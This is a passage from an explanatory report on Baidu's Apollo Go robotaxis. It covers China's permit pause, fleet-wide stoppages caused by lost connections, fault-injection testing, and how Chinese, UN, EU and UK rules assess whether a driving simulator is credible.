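The pause seems to have had a limited effect on Baidu's rivals. Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026) reports that Pony.ai had over 1,700 cars by 24 May, up about 250 from two months earlier. Some of the added cars may have had permits from before the pause, or regulators may have applied it less strictly than Bloomberg's sources described.

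In July, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had completed an industry-wide review in late June and that some cities were issuing permits again. According to the story, which The Star ran as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), the driving-software company Momenta was one of the first to receive a permit, for trials in Shenzhen.

As of early December 2026, the nationwide pause appears to be over, although the ministries do not seem to have announced its start or end. Pony.ai's fleet grew by about 1,000 cars between late May and the end of September, which would be hard to explain if the pause had continued. But the return to normal was uneven. In early September, Apollo Go still served only the suburbs of Wuhan, not its busy centre.

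Some cities now have detailed rules for stranded cars. Shanghai's rules, in force since 30 October, require operators to send staff to a stranded driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide. They also require one remote safety officer per car or, with special approval, one for every three cars.

### Driving mistakes and fleet failures

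In August 2025, an Apollo Go car with a passenger inside fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. Engineers could use Apollo World to simulate the pit with different barriers and lighting, and find out when the AI Driver fails to stop.

In Wuhan, the AI Driver may have recognised everything around it and stopped because its instructions told it to. To represent that, the equation for the car's action needs another input:

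aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ, m₁, …, mₜ)

As before, π is the AI Driver and o₁, …, oₜ is the sensor data up to moment t. The new term, mₜ, is whatever reaches the car over the network at that moment, such as a new route, advice from a remote assistant, or nothing. Published descriptions of Apollo World's loop include only camera images and lidar points. If Baidu's tests leave out mₜ, or assume that messages always arrive, the simulated cars can never lose their connection.

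| Part that fails | Example | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Driving judgement | The car does not recognise a pit | Simulated roads, traffic and sensor data |
| Network | The car loses its connection at a junction | Delay or block messages in simulation and on a test track |
| Servers | A fault in one data centre affects a whole city | Switch off servers in a copy of the real system |
| Remote assistance | Many cars ask for help at once | Send simulated requests to real staff |
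| Fleet control | A faulty command stops every car | Send it to simulated cars, then to a few real ones |

The last three rows concern parts that many cars share. If each of 1,000 cars independently stopped for half an hour once every 1,000 hours, an average of 0.5 cars would be stopped at any moment, and the chance of 100 being stopped at once would be less than one in 10¹⁸⁰. The stoppages in Wuhan must therefore have had a common cause.

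Driving more kilometres gives little evidence about such causes. If a server has run for two years without an outage, the upper bound on its outage rate is 1.5 a year by the rule of three, whether 10 cars or 1,000 depend on it. Apollo Go's 240 million driverless kilometres contain far fewer independent tests of its servers than of its braking.

### Testing a lost connection

Engineers can test these failures by causing them deliberately, a method called fault injection. For a single car, they could cut the connection at a junction, in a tunnel or on an expressway, and vary how long it stays down. The car's response is partly a driving decision, so Apollo World would be useful here.

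Suppose a robotaxi loses its connection and stops in the middle lane of an expressway. A van behind it changes lanes late, and the next driver sees the stationary robotaxi only 60 metres ahead. That driver is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car covers 30 metres before the driver brakes and would need another 33 to stop, so it hits the robotaxi at about 6 metres per second (23 km/h).

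The robotaxi could avoid this by using its own sensors and stored maps to drive on to an exit. If the exit is a kilometre away and the robotaxi travels at 15 metres per second, it must drive for about 67 seconds without a connection. Engineers could simulate both responses in the same traffic and compare the number of collisions.

They also have to decide how long the car should wait before treating the connection as lost. Suppose 1,000 cars each have 20 interruptions a day that last more than two seconds, and one interruption in 1,000 lasts more than a minute. Stopping after two seconds would cause 20,000 unnecessary stops a day, while waiting a minute would cause 20. But in a long, citywide outage like the one in Wuhan, every car would still stop, only 58 seconds later.

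Baidu could look for shared faults by connecting a virtual fleet to a copy of its real servers and switching off one of the copied servers. The simulated cars would only have to send and receive the same messages as real cars. They would not need realistic camera images, so Baidu could run thousands of them without much computing power. The copy would need the same software and settings as the real servers, because the test would miss a wrong setting that exists only in the real system.

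Remote assistance needs a separate test because staffing that is more than enough on an ordinary day can be far too low in an outage. If one assistant looks after 20 cars and each car needs five minutes of help every ten hours, the assistant is busy for only a sixth of the time. But if all 20 cars ask for help at once, the last one has to wait 95 minutes. With three cars per assistant, the longest wait would be ten minutes.

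Waymo had a similar problem in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights. Waymo said its cars sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up.

If the connection has failed, remote assistants cannot connect to the cars, and staff have to travel to them. Getting to 100 cars within 15 minutes could take almost 100 crews, stationed across the city in advance. Giving each car the ability to leave the traffic lane by itself is far more practical.

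None of the launch reports for Apollo World, including Lucia's, mentions lost connections, server faults or remote assistants. Baidu may test these with other tools, but it has not said so publicly.

The company already knew of such tests. A draft Beijing standard for track tests, *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分：乘用车*, has sections on communication between car and cloud and on minimal-risk strategies. An explanatory note from 北京市市场监督管理局, the city's market regulator, lists a Baidu company among the standard's drafters. Shanghai's technical scheme for testing driverless cars (2023) also covers how a car detects and responds to failures. But an operator whose car passes such a test on an empty track, with staff waiting beside it, may still be unable to cope when 100 cars stop at once.

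### The Chinese standard

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. (A Level 3 car drives itself but needs a person ready to take over.) Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, told Xinhua's 唐诗凝 (2026) in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* that a Level 4 car carrying out its minimal-risk strategy should aim to move to a safe area clear of traffic and stop there. Cars standing in the main lanes of an expressway would clearly miss that goal.

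According to the ifeng commentary, the version submitted for approval in June also required the car to choose a reasonable response by itself if communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance too.

The authorities approved the standard on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It will require a driving system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. Manufacturers must "carry out simulation, field and road tests" during development, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

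Independent testing bodies then check the manufacturer's safety processes and safety file, and run confirmation tests. According to Beijing Youth Daily's *自动驾驶系统研发验证过程中须开展道路试验* (2026), these combine track, road and simulation tests. A company could therefore submit results from a simulator like Apollo World, but it would still need track and road tests. The ministry's summary gives no formula for how many road kilometres a simulated kilometre can replace.

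For simulation, the testing bodies use GB/T 47025-2026, which took effect on 28 January. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which companies do not normally have to follow, but it has force in practice because the mandatory standard's tests rely on it. It covers test procedures and whether simulation tools are accurate enough for their results to count as evidence.

Baidu helped draft T/CTS 34—2025, a voluntary industry standard for simulated tests of whether a car obeys traffic rules. What seems to be an earlier draft of the standard has an annex on assessing the simulator's credibility, which it marks as a binding part of the text. Baidu has not published such an assessment of Apollo World.

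On 10 November, a national committee published more specific draft guidance on how to test end-to-end driving systems such as Baidu's, with comments due by 10 December. Guidance of this type is not binding, even in its final form.

### Credibility in the United Nations rules

The United Nations approved its first global technical regulation on automated driving, GTR No. 26, in June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is a parallel text with a different legal effect. Countries that apply a UN Regulation recognise approvals that other participating countries grant under it, while a global technical regulation binds manufacturers only once a country has put it into national law. China takes part only in the system of global technical regulations, and its industry ministry says GB 44721-2026 covers all the core technical requirements of GTR No. 26.

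The UN's approach to simulation comes from its earlier guidelines on validating automated driving, known as NATM (New Assessment/Test Method). The guidelines are not binding. They treat credibility as a question of whether a simulator is "fit for purpose" as well as accurate, so a simulator could be credible for testing lane changes and not for testing emergency stops on snow. The developer has to supply four kinds of evidence:

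- Management: which version of the simulator produced each result, where its data came from, and whether the people running it have the necessary experience.
- Analysis: what the simulator covers, what it leaves out, and how dangerous an error in it would be.
- Verification: whether the software computes what its developers intended, and which inputs affect the results most.
- Validation: how closely the results match physical tests, by measures suited to the purpose, and how uncertain the match is.

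*面向自动驾驶产品准入的仿真可信度评估体系* (张子晗, 吕斌斌 and colleagues, 2026) proposes a credibility assessment for approving self-driving cars that uses the same four parts. The European Union has made a similar assessment part of binding law through Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles. The regulation would matter to Baidu in Germany.

Verification is the hardest part for a learned world model. In a conventional simulator, an engineer can find the formula for braking distance and check it. Apollo World may have no such formula, so engineers would have to test its output, for example by making the simulated road wetter in small steps and checking that the braking distance never gets shorter.

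Updates to Apollo World would also be hard to manage. If Baidu retrains the model on new recordings from its fleet, simulated drivers may react differently everywhere, including in situations that Baidu has already validated. A comparison of simulated and real driving made in March would then be weak evidence that simulated results from June are accurate. Baidu could keep one version unchanged for official tests and improve another for training, but the official version would become outdated as traffic changed.

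The Wuhan outage would be relevant to the analysis part, where a developer has to state what its simulator leaves out. If Apollo World does not simulate network failures, Baidu could still use its results as evidence of good driving, as long as it declared the gap and supplied other evidence about that risk.

### Requirements in the United Kingdom

FintecDaily reports that Baidu began testing on public roads in London in late July 2026 and plans to offer rides to the public in 2027. The main law there is the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. The government must also issue safety principles that aim for a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers".

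Parliament has passed the Act, but the authorisation scheme depends on further regulations, which the government planned to complete in the second half of 2027. The Act sets no accuracy threshold for simulators and no minimum number of test kilometres, and leaves those details to the regulations and the authorities that apply them.

The Act also treats the car and the company that runs it separately. A car without a responsible person on board needs a licensed operator, whose duties include detecting and responding to problems during a journey. A stranded fleet would therefore raise questions about the operator's licence even if every car had driven well. Tests in Apollo World could support Baidu's case for the car, but they could support its case as an operator only if they included servers, remote staff and many cars in trouble at once.

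Even for the car, a simulator that Baidu had validated only in China would not yet be fit for purpose in London. It would have to reproduce left-hand traffic and pedestrians who may legally cross most streets wherever they like. Baidu would need to compare its simulated road users with real ones in London, where its cars have been on public roads only since July.
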